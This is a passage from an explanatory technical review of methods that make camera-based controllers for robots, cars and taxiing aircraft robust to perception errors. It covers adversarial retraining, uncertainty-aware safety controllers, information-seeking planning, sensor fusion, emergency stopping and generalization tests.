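(∂J/∂x̂) × (∂x̂/∂image) × δ.

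An attack on the network alone uses only the middle factor. Including the first factor directs the search toward errors that the controller can't compensate for.

In tests on robot navigation, object handling and an autonomous aircraft, retraining on these images improved control in unfamiliar scenes by up to 36.2% compared with standard augmentation. That is the largest gain, and a typical one could be much smaller.

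The method requires a controller with a differentiable cost function, and engineers have to repeat the search if they change the controller. It also covers only the kinds of scenes the search can generate. Visual retraining doesn't correct calibration faults, such as a twisted camera mount.

### Controllers that allow for perception errors

A controller can treat each camera reading as a range of possible positions, which can be narrow where the camera is accurate and wide where it isn't. Lower-gain filters, by contrast, reduce the effect of random noise equally in every situation.

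In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) learn this range from pairs of true and estimated states. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value and its uncertainty. For each camera reading, it predicts the average error and the spread around that average. The method uses the average to correct known biases. For example, if a reading of 2 metres usually comes from a true position of 1.5 metres, it subtracts half a metre.

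The controller must then be safe for every state in the range. Sun and colleagues check this with a barrier function h, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. With the setting they used, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −0.1 h

for every state in the range. Suppose that h is simply a car's distance from the edge of its lane in metres. At exactly 1 metre from the edge, the car may approach it at no more than 0.1 metres per second. If the estimate could be wrong by 0.3 metres, the car may be only 0.7 metres from the edge, so the limit falls to 0.07. If the range is so wide that the car could be near either edge, no command may satisfy the condition. The training procedure responds by collecting more data around such readings.

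Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle, a pole balanced on a cart, and lane keeping in CARLA with a learned lane detector. They started each system where it would leave the safe region within a second if the controller did nothing. Controllers that treated the readings as exact failed in 58%, 85% and 61% of runs, respectively. The new method failed less often in all three tests.

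The guarantee behind the word "certifiably" covers only single readings. Each range has a 95% probability of containing the true state, but according to the paper, this doesn't extend to a whole journey. If the errors were independent, the ranges for ten readings would all contain the true state only about 60% of the time.

### Moving to where the camera is more accurate

If the camera's accuracy varies from place to place, a machine can choose a route that gives it better images. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) plans the route and the response to later readings together. The researchers use a large pre-trained vision network to compress each image into a few numbers, then fit a function b(x) that estimates the largest error in those numbers at each state x.

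From b(x) and a model of motion, the planner calculates a tube around the route that contains every state the machine could reach. In simplified form, each point on the route must satisfy

distance to obstacle ≥ effect of disturbances + effect of camera errors.

The last term shrinks if the machine has passed through places where b(x) is small. A detour to such a place can therefore make a narrow passage safe.

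The table compares VISION-SLS with two alternatives and gives the share of 750 simulated runs that broke a safety limit. The light–dark test is a standard problem in which position readings are accurate in only one part of the map.

| Test | VISION-SLS | Plan that assumes exact readings | Plan that seeks information but leaves no safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light–dark | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
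| Car with overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Drone with onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |

Seeking information without a safety margin was the worst choice in every test. In the drone test, the simpler method, which assumed exact readings, was as safe as VISION-SLS.

The car broke a limit in 12 runs, although the method is meant to guarantee that it never does. The guarantee holds only if every error stays within its bound, b(x). Leeman and colleagues fit b(x) to sampled errors with a penalty for any that exceed it, but some can still exceed it. They also needed about 300,000 training samples for the car and 2 million for the drone.

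### What happens when the calibration no longer holds

Both methods assume that errors during operation resemble those in the calibration data. Leeman and colleagues say their bound is most reliable near that data. A change in lighting breaks the assumption even on a familiar route, because the same position produces a different image.

Suppose engineers measure TaxiNet's daytime errors at no more than 0.3 metres. They then plan for the aircraft to deviate by up to 1.2 metres with perfect readings, which leaves 0.3 metres for those errors under Boeing's 1.5-metre limit. At night, a lasting bias of 0.8 metres could increase the deviation to 2 metres. The controller would still calculate a tube within the limit, because it would still assume the daytime error bound.

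Planning to gain information could then do harm, because the planner would send the aircraft to the part of the runway where the camera was most accurate by day, and the centreline there might be too dim at night. Chakraborty and Bansal found such a place 190 metres along their runway.

Engineers can measure the bound again under the new conditions. Leeman and colleagues report that a few samples were enough in their tests and that the perception network didn't need retraining. But each sample must be paired with the true position, and somebody must notice that conditions have changed. Starting with a wider bound avoids some of this work but also rules out narrow routes that would have been safe.

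### Adding other sensors

Another sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the camera. Inertial sensors don't depend on light, but their errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer is off by 0.05 metres per second squared, the position error is 2 millimetres after 0.3 seconds, 0.6 metres after 5 seconds and 2.5 metres after 10. Inertial sensors are therefore good enough for the moment at a tunnel mouth when the camera's exposure is wrong, but not for a drive through fog.

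Radar can't detect painted lines, so it is more useful for detecting a vehicle ahead than for keeping a car in its lane. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it works in the dark. It can often detect reflective paint, but fog scatters its light too.

To combine a camera reading y₁ with another reading y₂, engineers can use the Kalman filter's weighting:

x̂ = w y₁ + (1 − w) y₂, with w = R₂ / (R₁ + R₂),

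where R₁ and R₂ are the two error variances. Suppose the camera's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the lidar's 0.3 metres. The camera then gets a weight of 0.9. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is 0.095 metres, barely better than the camera alone.

The lidar becomes valuable when the camera deteriorates, but only if the weights change. In darkness, the camera's standard deviation might rise to 0.5 metres. Reducing the camera's weight from 0.9 to the correct value of 0.26 gives a combined standard deviation of 0.26 metres. Keeping the weight at 0.9 gives 0.45 metres, which is worse than using the lidar alone.

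A wrong camera reading does more damage when the system assigns it low uncertainty. If a shadow shifts the reading by 1 metre, the combined estimate is off by 0.9 metres, but the system still calculates a standard deviation of less than 0.1 metres. Adding the lidar barely reduces the error and slightly lowers the calculated uncertainty.

Comparing the two readings can reveal the fault. Their difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres, so a bias of 1 metre lies just outside a limit of three standard deviations. If the random errors are independent, a bias of 0.3 metres reaches the same limit when the difference is averaged over about ten readings. Unlike the innovation in a filter, this difference doesn't fade as the estimate adapts to the fault, so it can expose a lasting cross-track bias that TaxiNet's readings alone can't.

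When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one if at most one fails at a time. Using two cameras behind the same windscreen is a poor choice for this, because glare can blind both at once. Averaging two equally accurate sensors halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

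### Slowing down and stopping

When none of the sensors is good enough for normal driving, the machine can still change how it moves. Suppose a car in fog can detect an obstacle only 50 metres ahead and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If it relies on a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, it can travel at up to about 49 kilometres per hour and still stop in time. If it brakes by itself within half a second, it can travel at up to about 78 kilometres per hour. However, slowing down doesn't remove a bias in the perception system's estimates.

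A machine that stops must still steer while it brakes. If the taxiing aircraft loses its camera input at 5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it rolls straight ahead with its nose 3 degrees off course, it will drift 0.65 metres sideways over that distance. With the gentler braking that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, it needs 50 metres to stop and would drift 2.6 metres. Firm braking is safer here if false alarms are rare and nothing follows close behind.

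Stopping isn't always safe. A car that halts in its lane in fog may cause a crash, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. Such machines need enough sensing to reach a safe place, so engineers have to choose a backup sensor that is adequate for that last manoeuvre.

### Tests on conditions the method was not built for

A method trained on simulated rain should help in simulated rain, but it is harder to show that it helps with problems its designers did not foresee. The methods differ most in this respect.

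Sobolewski and colleagues trained their repair network twice, first without fog and snow, then without rain and snow. The table gives the typical cross-track error in the conditions left out of training. The last column is for a controller retrained on the same corruptions as the repair network and used without repair.

| Condition left out | No remedy | Repair network | Retrained controller |
|---|---|---|---|
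| Fog | 1.14 m | 1.09 m | 2.34 m |
| Snow (first training set) | 2.12 m | 1.83 m | 2.25 m |
| Rain | 2.26 m | 1.51 m | 1.58 m |
| Snow (second training set) | 2.12 m | 2.00 m | 2.12 m |

Repair worked almost as well in unfamiliar rain as it did after training on rain, but it helped much less in snow. Fog was a poor test of repair because the original controller drove better in fog than in clear conditions. Retraining can also do harm, since training on darkness, noise and rain doubled the error in fog. The paper does not report how much these figures varied, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

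ACO-MoE kept between 70% and 97% of the clean score under six unfamiliar kinds of corruption. This range is less impressive given that the controller kept 73% under the seven familiar kinds without any repair. The dim room was a partly new test, because the training images had only simulated darkness. The router still classified the real darkness as low light every time.

The evidence that SALT and Lens generalize is stronger, because neither trains on any particular corruption and so every corruption in their tests was new. SALT recovered a much smaller share of the lost performance than ACO-MoE did on corruptions it had trained on, although the tasks and models were different. Lens produces better pictures, but they have not yet been shown to improve control.

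For the controllers with error bounds, an unfamiliar condition tests whether the bound still holds. The simulated results for both controllers come from the same kind of conditions as their calibration data, so they show that the controllers work well when the bound is correct. Testing the daytime bound at night would show how much safety remains when the bound is wrong.
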